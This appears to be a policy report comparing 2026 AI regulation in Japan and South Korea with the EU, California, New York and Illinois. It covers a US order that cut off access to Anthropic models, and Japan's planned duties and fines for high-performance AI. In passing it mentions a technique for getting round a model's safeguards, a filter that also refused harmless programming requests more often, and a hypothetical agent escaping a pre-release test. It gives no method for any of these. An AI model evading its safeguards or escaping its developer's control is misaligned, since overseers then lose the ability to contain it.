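By September 2026 the government was also planning a model specialised in cybersecurity, which the Korean press calls "K-Mythos". The Korean information security industry association wanted to join the project and contribute the skills of 340 companies (김 (2026), in *KISIA 회장 "한국, 보안 잘하는 나라...정부가 좋은 고객돼야*). A specialised model is a more realistic aim than matching the American laboratories at everything. But finding flaws in code depends heavily on general programming ability, so "K-Mythos" may still need to be built on a strong general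 model.

경향신문 reported that the South Korean government had decided before the order to join OpenAI's cybersecurity consortium, which gave it another American option. Having this option protects South Korea if only Anthropic has a problem, but not if the US government restricts other American companies too. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that in late June the US asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

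### Japan: which links in the chain to control

Japan had begun to prepare for AI-assisted hacking before the order. Its financial regulator formed a 36-member group on cyber threats in May, with Anthropic and OpenAI taking part.

Japan's ruling Liberal Democratic Party published its *AI White Paper 2.0* (2026) in May, before the restriction. It argues that owning a domestic general-purpose model isn't enough to make a country independent. An AI service also needs chips, computing power, cloud services, data, applications, communications and people to operate it, and another country could cut off any of these. The party therefore wants to replace the goal of "Sovereign AI", meaning a Japanese model, with "AI Sovereignty", meaning enough control over the whole chain to keep operating and to negotiate.

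In defence, critical infrastructure, public administration and advanced research, the paper recommends that Japan make sure it can replace a supplier and withstand a disruption. Elsewhere, Japan should use the world's best technology, whoever makes it. It should also become a supplier that others can't do without, building on its strength in chipmaking equipment, wafers and materials. For Japan's own AI, the party favours robots and models for particular industries, which can learn from the know-how of Japanese factories and hospitals.

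Masaaki Taira, who was deputy head of the group behind the paper, later compared access to AI models with oil supplies. He said importing countries could last several months if shipments through the Strait of Hormuz stopped, but an American order to switch off Fable 5 would end access immediately. He still thought Japanese companies would find it extremely hard to compete with the largest general-purpose models.

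The order supports the paper's case for having substitutes ready. A company that used Fable 5 for programming could switch to an older Claude model the same evening, with some loss of quality. A power company that relied on Mythos to find flaws in its control software might have had no equally good substitute. These two groups are hard to keep separate, because a model bought for ordinary office work can become part of critical infrastructure once enough hospitals and banks depend on it.

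The paper's optimistic view of indispensable suppliers seems less justified. South Korea already has such suppliers in Samsung and SK hynix, which are among the largest makers of the memory chips that AI needs, but this didn't exempt them from the order. South Korea's position may have helped in private, or might matter more in a longer dispute.

### Elsewhere in the region

The order applied equally to users in Taiwan, Singapore and the rest of Southeast Asia. In Taiwan, TechNews covered it largely as a story about the Korean carrier. The Singaporean ministers who called for safeguards that autumn were talking about AI agents breaking into outside systems, not about losing access to a model.

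### Does dependence weaken a regulator?

A regulator's most serious threat to a foreign developer is to keep its product off the market. If the country's banks, hospitals and security agencies rely on that product, a ban would hurt them too, and the developer knows this. By this argument, a government that depends on foreign models will write weaker rules or hesitate to enforce them.

The June order gives this argument only limited support. It showed that supply can end within hours, for reasons unrelated to the buyer's own laws. Ha and Taira both worried about that, but neither said it would make their governments easier on developers. Proposals for stricter rules followed in both countries. Korean legislators introduced bills that summer, including one to designate high-risk models, and in November Japan outlined duties and penalties for high-performance AI. Dependence didn't prevent these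 proposals, though it may still affect what becomes law and how strictly officials apply it.

The opposite argument is that developers need customers, partners and investors abroad, so a government can set conditions for access to its market. South Korea's Samsung and SK hynix had reportedly invested about a trillion won in Anthropic. On 17 June, with both models still switched off, Anthropic opened an office in Seoul and signed a memorandum of understanding with MSIT, in which it named SK Telecom among its local partners. The ministry had expected both steps since May, according to DigitalToday, but Anthropic could have postponed them. It evidently valued the Korean market and good relations with the ministry.

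None of this brought the models back sooner for Korean users. Lutnick's second letter helped US organisations first, and much of the public pressure on him came from American cybersecurity experts. Market access gives a regulator some influence over a company, but in June the company's home government made the decision.

The US government also gained the most from the settlement. Anthropic promised to expand the government's early access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, provide staff to help with testing, and quickly report serious ways around its safeguards. Anthropic says these promises build on nearly two years of cooperation, so the order may not have produced all of them. But the AI safety institutes in Tokyo, Seoul and Singapore have to ask for such access, and none of their governments could have shut down Fable 5 worldwide to get it. Anthropic also trained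 a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but refuses harmless programming requests more often. Customers in Asia got that filter too, although it came out of talks between Anthropic and the US government.

The episode is a weak test of either argument because it was short, older models remained available, and the Korean organisations had barely started. It offers little evidence of what would happen if a ministry tried to enforce its own law against a foreign model the country already used every day. A domestic model would then help the regulator only if it was good enough for the country to manage without the foreign one. A Korean company could also download a Chinese open model, which nobody can switch off remotely. But US officials had reportedly turned against SK Telecom over suspected links to China, so relying on a Chinese model could make it harder to regain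 access to American ones.

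## Japan, 2026: adding duties and penalties for high-performance AI

On 27 November 2026 a Japanese government panel presented an outline for amending the AI Promotion Act, a 2025 law that has no penalties. Providers of high-performance AI would have to take safety measures and report serious harm, and the government could fine those that ignored its orders. A seven-person working group had begun discussing the amendment only a month earlier.

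### The Basic Plan of 14 July

Four days before the Cabinet adopted Japan's first AI Basic Plan in December 2025, Prime Minister Takaichi asked for a fuller version by summer 2026. Working groups on investment, institutional reform, training and data met in February and March, according to an April 2026 Cabinet Office paper. On the day of Takaichi's request, the LDP made an urgent proposal to strengthen the country's AI safety institute. The party wanted developers worldwide to commission the institute to evaluate frontier models before release.

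On 7 April 2026 Anthropic gave a limited group of organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview. The model could find unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers and write working code to exploit them. Asia Today's *'해킹하는 AI' 등장 日 비상* (2026), citing the Japanese daily Mainichi, reports that this release directly triggered the change in Japan's policy. It adds that doubts had spread in Japan about letting companies regulate such models themselves.

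The government published a draft of the revised plan on 19 June, as Jiji Press' *Japan seeks global alliance with developers to curb AI risks* reported. The draft put the AI safety institute in charge of evaluating models' cybersecurity abilities. The institute would work more closely with developers and foreign governments to get access to the latest models. The government would use the evaluation results to press software suppliers to fix flaws faster, according to Asia Today.

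The public had less than a week to comment. The Japan Association of New Economy, a business federation, told the Cabinet Office on 23 June that this was too short to gather industry's views and asked for about a month. It had made the same complaint about the consultation on the guidelines that the 2025 Act requires.

The Cabinet adopted the revised plan on 14 July. The Cabinet Office's *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026) promises "responsible agile governance", which combines legal rules, technical controls built into AI systems, and better management in the organisations that use them. It also commits ministries to reviewing their systems, "including those under the AI Act". That gave officials a mandate to reconsider the law ten months after it took full effect.

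Much of the plan is still about promoting AI. The government had already given 180,000 of its employees access to a generative AI service. The plan adopts the idea of "AI Sovereignty" from the LDP's AI White Paper 2.0, published in May. The plan also includes implementing a 2026 amendment to the privacy law. The amendment lets companies pass on personal data without consent if the recipient uses it only for AI development or similar statistical work, but it also introduces penalties for breaking these conditions.

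### The working group and its members

The Cabinet Office took up the legal review in October. On 26 October its AI expert panel discussed what public services, industry and disaster response might look like in 2030. Takaichi wanted a report on this by the end of the year. Officials also presented the members and schedule of three working groups, one of which was to consider how the law should deal with high-performance AI that could endanger people's lives through misuse or unexpected behaviour. This account comes from *政府のAI戦略専門調査会、2030年の「AX」像の試案を提示 AI法改正の議論や指標づくりへ作業部会* (2026) in 日本時事新聞, a small news site that has closely followed the Cabinet Office's papers on the review.

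Most of the seven members had taken part in the discussions that led to the 2025 Act:

| Member | Position | Role in 2024 and 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Joji Shishido (chair) | University of Tokyo | Witness before the study group |
| Naoto Ikegai | Hitotsubashi University | Co-author of the LDP outline; study group member |
| Jun Okada | Lawyer | Co-author of the LDP outline; AI Strategy Council member |
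| Keiji Tonomura | Lawyer | Co-author of the LDP outline; study group member |
| Miho Naganuma | Keidanren, the business federation | Study group member |
| Yosuke Okada | Chief executive of ABEJA, an AI company | His company was a witness |
| Naoaki Okazaki | Institute of Science Tokyo | Not a member of either body |

So the members included three of the five people who proposed penalties for frontier developers in February 2024. The published record again omits speakers' names, so outsiders can't tell whether these three argued for their old proposal.

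At the first meeting, on 28 October, the state minister Akihisa Shiozaki said it was no longer enough to debate whether to tighten or loosen regulation. Members then discussed Article 16, under which the government collects information about AI and advises companies. One said the article worked in some places and not in others, and that the time might have come to require some disclosure by law. Another pointed out that the article assumes someone's rights have already been harmed. It was unclear whether officials could ask for a report when harm was only a risk, according to 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討* (2026).

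Members also noted that the laws for particular industries deal mostly with how people use AI and leave the development and testing of models unregulated. But some warned against treating every AI risk as a subject for AI law. They said companies might hold back if they couldn't tell whether a rule applied to them, and domestic firms would carry most of the burden if Japan couldn't enforce the rule abroad. Members also raised emergency orders, immediate penalties for violations, and open models whose developer nobody can identify.

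### From four items to an outline

At the second meeting, on 11 November, the secretariat divided AI into systems above a certain level of performance and all others, and divided risks into specified ones and all others. It saw a strong need for binding rules only where a high-performance system posed a specified risk. Existing laws and guidelines would deal with all other cases. The binding rules would apply first to companies that provide AI as a service, because criminal law and industry laws already cover much of what users do.

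The members held their third meeting, on 18 November, by circulating papers, so they didn't discuss the skeleton of their report face to face. 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る* (2026) gives the fullest account of that skeleton. Infobae's *Japón prepara multas para las empresas de IA, incluidas las extranjeras* (2026), which draws on Japanese, Korean and other press reports, gives the most detailed account of the 27 November outline. The table combines these accounts.

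| Subject | Draft of 11 November | Skeleton of 18 November | Outline of 27 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety measures | A duty for high-performance AI | The same | Includes blocking answers that help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass harm |
| Reports | From companies to the government | After serious harm, and when officials ask | Also when a company detects a concrete risk of serious harm |
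| Official action | Recommendation, then an order if necessary | The same | An order if the company ignores a recommendation without a valid reason |
| Penalties | For disobeying an order | For breaching a reporting duty or an order | For disobeying an order or a request for a report |
| AI safety institute | Role under discussion | Larger role | Possible technical investigations |

The weapons are chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive. Infobae, citing the South Korean newspaper Seoul Economic Daily, reports that companies would also have to verify the identity or attributes of people who use AI with strong hacking abilities. This check might stop anonymous criminals, but it could also inconvenience security researchers, who use the same abilities to find flaws before criminals do.

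Suppose a popular chatbot helps someone write code that shuts down a Japanese hospital's computers. The chatbot's provider would have to tell the government once it detected the harm. Officials could then ask how the attacker got past the safeguards and recommend a stronger filter. If the provider refused without a valid reason, they could order it to install one. The provider could be fined only for disobeying that order or refusing to answer the officials' questions, not for the weak filter that let the attack happen.

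The Cabinet Office chose these indirect penalties deliberately. In the skeleton, it rejected direct penalties for what companies do or fail to do in AI research and use, and said it would be inappropriate to regulate AI development or use as such. This protects a company that made an honest mistake with a new technology, but it also lets a careless provider wait for the government to find a problem, because correcting it at that point carries no penalty.

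It is still unclear whether a company would be penalized for failing to report a serious incident that the government doesn't know about. The skeleton's penalty for breaching a reporting duty would seem to cover this. According to Infobae's description of the outline, however, only disobeying an order or an official request would lead to a penalty, and officials can't ask about an incident they don't know of. If the bill follows that version, the duty to report unprompted will be hard to enforce.

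South Korea's penalties for neglecting safety duties are also indirect. Its act requires a general programme for managing risk, while Japan would specify dangers such as hacking and biological weapons.

### Which services the amendment would cover

A service would have to meet two conditions. First, its AI would have to be able to play a central part in causing serious harm. The Cabinet Office is considering an exemption for services that pose little risk by design, such as those that do only one narrow task. Second, people in Japan would have to use the service to some extent. VOV's *Nhật Bản thúc đẩy sửa đổi Luật Trí tuệ nhân tạo* describes this as a minimum number of users, although the outline gives no figure.

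The same conditions would apply to foreign providers. Jiji Press, in *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026), understood the intended targets to be OpenAI and Anthropic, and the Seoul Economic Daily also mentioned Google, Alibaba and DeepSeek. The law would not cover a service that has no connection with Japan and expects no users there.

Counting users makes sense for a national law, since a company can more easily see that it has duties in a country where it has many customers. But it is a poor way to find the models most useful to hackers. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a small group of organisations, so a high minimum number of users would have excluded the model that prompted the reform. An attacker abroad could also use a service with no Japanese customers against a Japanese power company. Whether the law covers such cases therefore depends largely on whether officials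 count users or consider how much damage even a few could do.

The focus on services leaves a second gap, because a laboratory that tests a model internally isn't yet providing it to anyone. One member had pointed out in October that no industry law covers this stage. The secretariat had planned to consider rules for research and development as well as for services, but the skeleton places the duties on "AI service providers". If an agent escaped from a pre-release test, its developer could probably argue that the duties didn't yet apply.

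Many Japanese companies build products on other companies' models. In the skeleton, the Cabinet Office said the original provider should take the safety measures, and it urged caution about placing the same duties on a business that only builds a safe model into its own service. If an insurance company ran a customer chatbot based on Claude, Anthropic would therefore do the main safety work, and the insurer would probably have few duties beyond existing laws and the general duty to cooperate.

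This reasoning is weaker for a company that removes a model's safeguards or retrains it for hacking. It is also weaker for one that runs an open model from a developer Japanese officials can't reach, because then nobody further up the chain has met the legal duties. Reports of the outline don't settle either case. In South Korea, a company in the first case can take on the developer's duties if it changes the model substantially.

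### The companies that did not cooperate

The Cabinet Office said it was moving beyond advice because some businesses had not cooperated with its investigations under Article 16. It didn't name the businesses, say how many there were or identify the investigations.

Even this brief admission is evidence against the 2025 Act's reliance on a duty without penalties. If the uncooperative companies were foreign, the electronics association JEITA was right to doubt that the approach would work on them, and if they were Japanese, the approach failed with domestic companies as well. The Cabinet Office presumably knows which, and could say so without disclosing trade secrets.

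The LDP's subcommittee on AI had reached a similar conclusion. Asia Today's *日자민, AI법 벌칙 검토* (2026), relaying a report in the newspaper Yomiuri, describes draft proposals for penalties aimed at companies that ignore requests for reports. The subcommittee pointed out that the EU penalises companies for withholding information, and feared that Japan would find information harder to get without a similar rule. The lawyers' 2024 outline had made nearly the same argument. The party's examples were deepfakes and foreign services that imitate anime and manga characters, whereas the amendment concentrates on cyberattacks, weapons and systems that behave unexpectedly.

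The government is handling copyright through voluntary rules. In August it presented a code asking generative AI companies to disclose what data they train on and how they collect it. Companies that accept the code notify the government, then either follow each principle or explain why they don't, according to Jiji Press. Rights holders whose main complaint is copying will therefore gain little from the new penalties.

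The Cabinet Office also cited growing fears in 2026 of AI-assisted attacks and the duties that California and the EU already impose. These reasons support a stronger law whether or not anyone refused to answer questions. So does the gap in Article 16, which gives officials no clear basis for asking even a cooperative company about a danger before harm occurs.

### What the companies asked for

Six companies appeared before the working group on 11 November: NTT, Sakana AI and SB Intuitions from Japan, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI from the United States. The Cabinet Office asked each how it saw the risks, what it did about them, and what binding or voluntary rules it thought necessary. It published four of the companies' papers but withheld OpenAI's and Sakana AI's.

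日本時事新聞 summarises the papers from Anthropic, Google and SB Intuitions. The table compares them with the skeleton and the outline.

| Company | Request | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Clear rules and oversight, limited to the most advanced developers | Largely the same approach |
| Anthropic | Mandatory reports of serious incidents | Included |
| Anthropic | Mandatory risk reports every six months | Not among the listed duties |
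| Anthropic | One evaluation and one report that every country accepts | A general aim of consistency with foreign rules |
| Anthropic | Reports to the Hiroshima AI Process count towards the legal duty | Not among the known provisions |
| Google | No rigid approach | Guidelines will hold the technical detail |
| Google | No duties before release | No known requirement for approval or testing, but safeguards would probably need to be ready at launch |
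| Google | Incident reports only for cases such as those that caused serious damage in Japan | A concrete risk of serious harm also counts |
| Google | Incident reports consistent with existing cybersecurity reporting | A general aim of avoiding duplicate procedures |
| Google | The same safety standards whatever a company's size or origin, and for open models too | Foreign firms included; services with few users probably left out |
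| SB Intuitions | Requests limited to necessary information, with care for trade secrets | Protection of secrets under consideration |
| SB Intuitions | Rules that work equally wherever the company or its servers are | Foreign services included; enforcement abroad unclear |

Anthropic wanted more regulation than the government has proposed. It called voluntary efforts insufficient and supported regular risk reports, which the lawyers' 2024 outline had also included. A frontier developer may favour such rules out of concern about the risks, because it already produces the reports, or because its rivals would have to produce them too. Google, by contrast, asked for a narrow reporting duty, but the government has so far rejected that request. Some of the dispute is about timing, since a report of a near miss might let the authorities prevent an attack, while a report sent after an attack helps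 them limit the damage.

SB Intuitions, a SoftBank subsidiary that develops Japanese language models, worried that the burden would fall on companies that Japanese officials could easily reach. SoftBank had made a related complaint about foreign rivals in the 2025 consultation.

### Agreement and influence

The overlap in the table is considerable, but it is weak evidence that the companies shaped the text. The secretariat presented its four-item draft on the same day as the hearing, so it must have written the core of the system (safety duties, reports, recommendations and orders) before the companies spoke. Private contacts could have influenced the draft earlier, but the published papers can't show that.

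Other points of agreement had also come up earlier. At their meeting on 28 October, members wanted rules that would be effective against foreign companies and criteria that firms could apply to themselves. In the 2025 consultation, companies had complained about burdensome investigations and differences from foreign law.

The companies are more likely to have influenced the skeleton on trade secrets and duplicate reports. SB Intuitions and Google raised these issues on 11 November, and both appear in the skeleton a week later. Neither was prominent in the reported October discussion. But a government lawyer drafting a power to demand technical information would think of trade secrets anyway. The minutes of the second meeting might show how members reacted to the companies, but the Cabinet Office had not published them by the following day.

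The withheld papers add to the uncertainty, because outsiders can't compare OpenAI's requests with the result. OpenAI is one of the companies most likely to have duties under the amendment. Sakana AI has another way to be heard, because its co-founder Ren Ito sat on the parent expert panel in November 2025. The Cabinet Office could have published a summary of the companies' views on whether Japan needs penalties without revealing details of their security, which they may have good reasons to keep private.

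### Who was not heard

All six witnesses develop AI. The hearing included no consumer association, trade union, rights holder or independent research group. No hospital, bank or electricity company spoke as a possible victim of an attack, although NTT runs critical communications networks as well as developing models. Alibaba and DeepSeek, which the Korean press expects the rules to cover, didn't appear.

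The working group has a narrower membership than the study group of 2024 and 2025, which included a representative of the national association of consumer advisers. The working group's members are academics, lawyers and people from business. Akiko Murakami, who heads the AI safety institute, sits on the parent panel but not on the working group, even though the amendment would give her institute more work.

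A small group of specialists can draft quickly, and the risks of AI-assisted hacking are technical. But some of the choices directly affect ordinary users, such as how a service would check their identity and what it would tell the government about their conversations. A privacy or consumer advocate would probably have asked about both.

A second panel is considering who should pay when AI causes loss. It first met on 24 November, with 12 experts and Shishido again as chair. It is focusing on AI agents, including cases where an agent buys something its user never wanted. According to Jiji Press' *Japan Govt Panel Kicks Off Talks on AI Liability*, it is unclear under current law whether the user, the service provider or the developer is responsible. The panel may report as early as June 2027, so any new rules on compensation will probably come later than those on giving information to officials.

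### What the government has not decided

The outline doesn't set the performance threshold, but it mentions training compute as one possible measure. At its first meeting, the working group saw a comparison of the EU's compute threshold with the higher one that California and other American states use. A member replied that the compute needed would fall over time and that officials should also measure what models can do. The advisers behind the 2025 Act had been sceptical of compute as a measure for similar reasons. A test that combined compute and capabilities would be more accurate, but Japan would need people who can run it, and its AI safety institute is short of them.

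The reporting deadline is also undecided. The outline mentions the 15 days that California generally allows and the 72 hours in laws due to take effect in New York and Illinois in 2027. South Korea expects a first notice within 24 hours. An early deadline would help when a cyberattack is spreading, but the provider may not yet know how its model was involved. A short first notice followed by a fuller report therefore seems the most practical choice.

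The newspaper Nikkei reported that officials might enter and inspect the premises of companies with weak safeguards, but the outline only commits the government to considering whether it needs this power and, if so, how to limit it and protect trade secrets. Inspecting an office in Tokyo might achieve little if the model and the staff who understand it are in California. No account of the outline mentions a duty to appoint a local representative, which South Korea imposes on larger foreign companies.

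Nikkei also reported fines of up to 100 million yen, about $627,000. The outline gives no figure and leaves the amount to be set by comparison with Japan's other digital laws. *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth* (Faisal, 2026) also reports prison terms of up to a year for individuals, but the better-sourced accounts don't confirm this.

| Jurisdiction | Maximum penalty for AI developers |
|---|---|
| Japan, as Nikkei reported | 100 million yen (about $627,000) |
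| South Korea | 30 million won (about $20,300) |
| California and other US states | $1 million |
| European Union, for general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million |

Nikkei's figure is about 30 times the South Korean maximum but small for the largest developers. The threat of an official order, and the publicity around it, would probably matter more to them. That threat would be stronger if Japan could order a company to suspend a service, but the reports don't make clear whether it could. A suspension would cut off Japanese users, as the US restriction did in June, so officials might hesitate to order one.

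The government plans to hold a public consultation and submit the bill to the Diet's ordinary session in 2027. It will also settle the details with the ruling coalition parties, VOV reports. The ordinary session normally opens in January and lasts 150 days, which leaves limited time for the consultation and the coalition talks. Press reports had given no dates for the consultation by early December. If it is as short as the one in June, consumer groups and smaller companies will have only a few days to respond to a bill that the working group prepared without hearing from them.

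## How the process compares with Europe and North America

Japan's officials compared their plans for high-performance AI with laws in the EU and several American states. EU lawmakers had added general-purpose models to a bill already well advanced, then left the details to a panel of experts. In California and New York, legislators wrote the bills themselves.

### The EU's late addition and its code of practice

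The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 without rules for general-purpose models. ChatGPT came out 19 months later, and the European Parliament and the member states both added such rules to their versions of the text. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy argued for self-regulation through codes of conduct instead. Negotiators settled the dispute that December in a 36-hour session, according to *Coded for Privileged Access*, a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying.

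The campaigners think this deal severely weakened the duties on developers. But the act still requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk, report serious incidents and protect their models from hackers. The negotiators left the details to a voluntary code of practice, which a company can follow to show that it complies with the act.

The Commission appointed 13 independent experts to write the code, starting in September 2024:

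- **14 November 2024:** The experts published the first draft and received 354 written submissions on it.
- **19 December:** They published the second draft and took comments until 15 January.
- **March 2025:** The third draft came out nearly a month late. It had 16 commitments for the riskiest models, according to European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*.
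- **10 July 2025:** The Commission published the final code, with ten commitments in its safety chapter. The experts may have merged some of the earlier ones.

The Commission counted about 1,000 stakeholders in the drafting of the code, but developers had better access than the rest. The experts held separate workshops for them and took minutes. The European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024) promised to share the minutes with all participants, but sources told Corporate Europe Observatory that this never happened. US companies made up nearly half of those invited to the workshops. About 350 other organisations had to submit questions in advance and could react to speakers only with emojis. Civil society groups had one workshop of their own after the third draft, when the organisers told them that only minor changes were possible.

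Google complained, correctly, that other participants heavily outnumbered the developers. *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) reported that a Commission spokesperson denied any favouritism and said everyone had used the same channels. The separate workshops make that hard to accept. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain offered a fairer defence, calling the arrangement a compromise because the act hadn't required the Commission to include civil society.

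The best evidence of corporate influence is a pair of confidential lobbying papers in which Google and Microsoft asked, in identical wording, for large-scale illegal discrimination to be moved from the mandatory risks to the optional ones. The experts made that change in the third draft. They may have had a legal reason, because the act defines systemic risk as specific to the most capable models, and much weaker software can also discriminate. Still, the evidence is about as good as Sheehan's for Tencent's influence on China's synthetic media rule.

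The US government also wrote to the Commission to oppose the code. In June 2025, *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, an opinion article in Tech Policy Press, complained that leading American companies had private meetings and exclusive access to the latest text. That month the campaigners complained to the European Ombudswoman about conflicts of interest, according to Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025). The campaigners' report had found that Wavestone, the lead consultancy helping the Commission with the code, also worked with Microsoft.

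*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists 21 companies that signed the whole code, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta, which had called the second draft "regulatory overreach", isn't on the list, and neither are Alibaba, DeepSeek and Naver. These four companies have the same duties under the EU's AI Act but must show compliance in another way.

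### California, New York and Illinois

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a stricter bill on frontier models in September 2024. State senator Scott Wiener introduced a narrower one, SB 53, in January 2025. Encode, an AI safety campaign group, was among its sponsors, and Anthropic later endorsed it. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025.

Anyone can follow the changes through the reports that committee staff write before each vote. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the July version of the bill would have had developers report incidents to the state's Attorney General and let the Attorney General redefine which companies the law covered. By the committee's later report, incident reports went to the Office of Emergency Services, and the technology department could only advise legislators on the law's scope. The legislature kept control over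 which companies the law covers, while South Korea's National Assembly left that decision to a decree.

New York's legislature passed its RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul proposed changes to scale it back after technology companies lobbied her, according to *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety* (Ha, 2025). In an unusual deal with legislators, she signed the original bill on 19 December and they promised to pass her changes afterwards.

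The state senate approved the changes by 58 votes to 1, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* (2026), and Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026. It reduced the penalties and brought the act closer to California's. It also gave rule-making power to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains. The final version kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, although Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* calls the deadline one of the most contentious points in the talks.

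New York has already begun registering companies under a law that takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to ZDNet Korea's *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로…안전관리 의무화 확산* (2026). Illinois also has a law with a 72-hour deadline that is due to take effect in 2027.

### Washington and Ottawa

The US federal government has mostly avoided imposing binding duties on developers. Haggard and McKinney describe a December 2025 order aimed at limiting conflicting state AI rules, and a June 2026 order under which the government and developers cooperate voluntarily on security. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee on safety, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police'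 AI development* (2026). Congress didn't vote on the accord, and no court can enforce it.

Canada tried to pass an AI law earlier than most countries. In June 2022 its government introduced an AI act as part of a larger privacy bill, without first consulting the public on the AI part. The bill left the definition of high-impact AI to regulations, much as South Korea's act leaves detailed criteria to a decree. In late 2023 the industry minister proposed adding duties for general-purpose systems, and a parliamentary committee began working through the text. The bill lapsed in January 2025, when the Prime Minister ended the parliamentary session.

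### Five questions

The table puts the same five questions to each case. The answers for Asia come from the earlier sections.

| Case | Who wrote the first draft? | Who was consulted, and what was published? | What did the legislature change? | What is left to later rules? | Who can punish whom? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | The Commission; 13 experts for the code | About 1,000 stakeholders; drafts published, but key lobbying papers confidential | Added general-purpose models | The code, guidelines and updates to the threshold | The Commission can fine developers |
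| California | A senator, with campaign groups | Committee reports published | Who receives reports; who can change the scope | Reporting procedure | The Attorney General can sue large developers |
| New York | Legislators | Governor's deal with legislators published, but not the talks | Passed the bill, then the governor's changes | Rules from a new state office | The Attorney General can sue large developers |
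| US accord | Not disclosed | Six companies signed | No vote | Almost everything | Nobody |
| Canada | The government | Committee hearings after the bill's introduction | Bill lapsed | Definition of high-impact AI | Nobody |
| China | The CAC, with experts | Public comments; origin of changes undisclosed | No vote | Tests, in standards | The CAC can sanction providers of public services |
| Japan, 2025 | Cabinet Office staff, with advisers | 4,557 comments counted; minutes without speakers' names | Main choices made before the bill | Plan and guidelines | Nobody |
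| Japan, 2026 | Cabinet Office staff, with advisers | Four of six companies' papers published | Not yet in the Diet | Threshold and deadline still open | The government could fine providers that disobey it |
| South Korea | Legislators, in 19 bills | Public comments on the decree; some groups published theirs | Wrote the act | Compute threshold and detailed criteria | The science ministry can fine companies that disobey orders |
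| Taiwan | Science council, then digital ministry | Public comments and hearings | Added a lead authority and a committee | Risk framework and sector rules | Nobody, under the act |
| Vietnam | Science ministry | Public comments while the text was changing | Duties for general-purpose models disappeared during the session | Fines and the high-risk list | Officials, once a decree sets the fines |
| Singapore | IMDA and sector regulators | Many of the companies named, but not who asked for what | No vote | Almost everything is guidance | Sector regulators, under their own laws |

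The role of legislatures does not divide neatly by region. South Korean legislators wrote their country's act, and Taiwan's legislators forced an unwilling cabinet to accept changes. Both did more of the drafting than the US Congress has done on frontier AI. The EU's legislators made the largest single addition, but the working detail is in the code written by experts.

Almost every government in the table delegates some decisions, but they differ on whether legislators set the compute threshold themselves. The EU wrote the threshold into its act, whereas South Korea's Assembly left it to the ministry. Companies therefore had to lobby on the EU threshold before the act was passed, while in South Korea they lobbied the ministry after the Assembly had voted.

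East and Southeast Asia differ most clearly from Europe and North America on penalties. The EU, California and New York can directly penalise a developer for breaking a safety or reporting duty. South Korea relies on indirect penalties for those duties, and Japan plans to do the same.

### A cyber incident under five sets of rules

Suppose a Canadian company with annual revenue of $5 billion offers a popular model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and an attacker uses it to break into an electricity company. The attack cuts power for six hours and causes $300 million in damage, but nobody is hurt. The table shows how each jurisdiction's rules would apply if the attack had happened there. The developer is foreign in all five jurisdictions, and the table treats New York's law, which starts in January, as already in force.

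| Rules | Whom the developer must tell | Deadline | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | The Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Five days under the code; "without undue delay" under the act | $150 million, or 3% of revenue |
| California | Office of Emergency Services, if the incident qualifies | 15 days | $1 million |
| New York | Department of Financial Services, if the incident qualifies | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
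| South Korea | Science ministry, if the model qualifies | 24 hours, with further reports within seven and 15 days | 30 million won (about $20,300), after an order |
| Japan's outline | The government | Undecided | Undecided; press reports say 100 million yen (about $627,000) |

The EU's deadlines for reporting incidents depend on the type of harm. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) gives a developer two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, counted from when the developer learns that its model was involved. A power cut that engineers repair in six hours would probably fall under the five-day deadline. The developer then provides updates on an unresolved incident at least every four weeks and sends a final report within 60 days of resolving it. A developer that hasn't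 signed the code has only the AI Act's vaguer deadline.

If a developer doesn't report an incident, the European Commission can demand information by a set date under *Article 91* of the EU AI Act. *Article 101* lets the Commission fine a company for refusing, for giving a misleading answer, or for negligently breaking the act, so a developer that hides an incident risks a fine before anyone has asked about it. The Commission has had these powers since 2 August 2026. A large fine would still have to survive a challenge in court.

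In California the developer might not have to report the incident. The law covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that it also covers a developer's loss of control over a model that results in death or injury. Damage of $300 million with no injuries meets neither test. If the power cut had put hospital patients in imminent danger, and the incident otherwise qualified, the developer would have had 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

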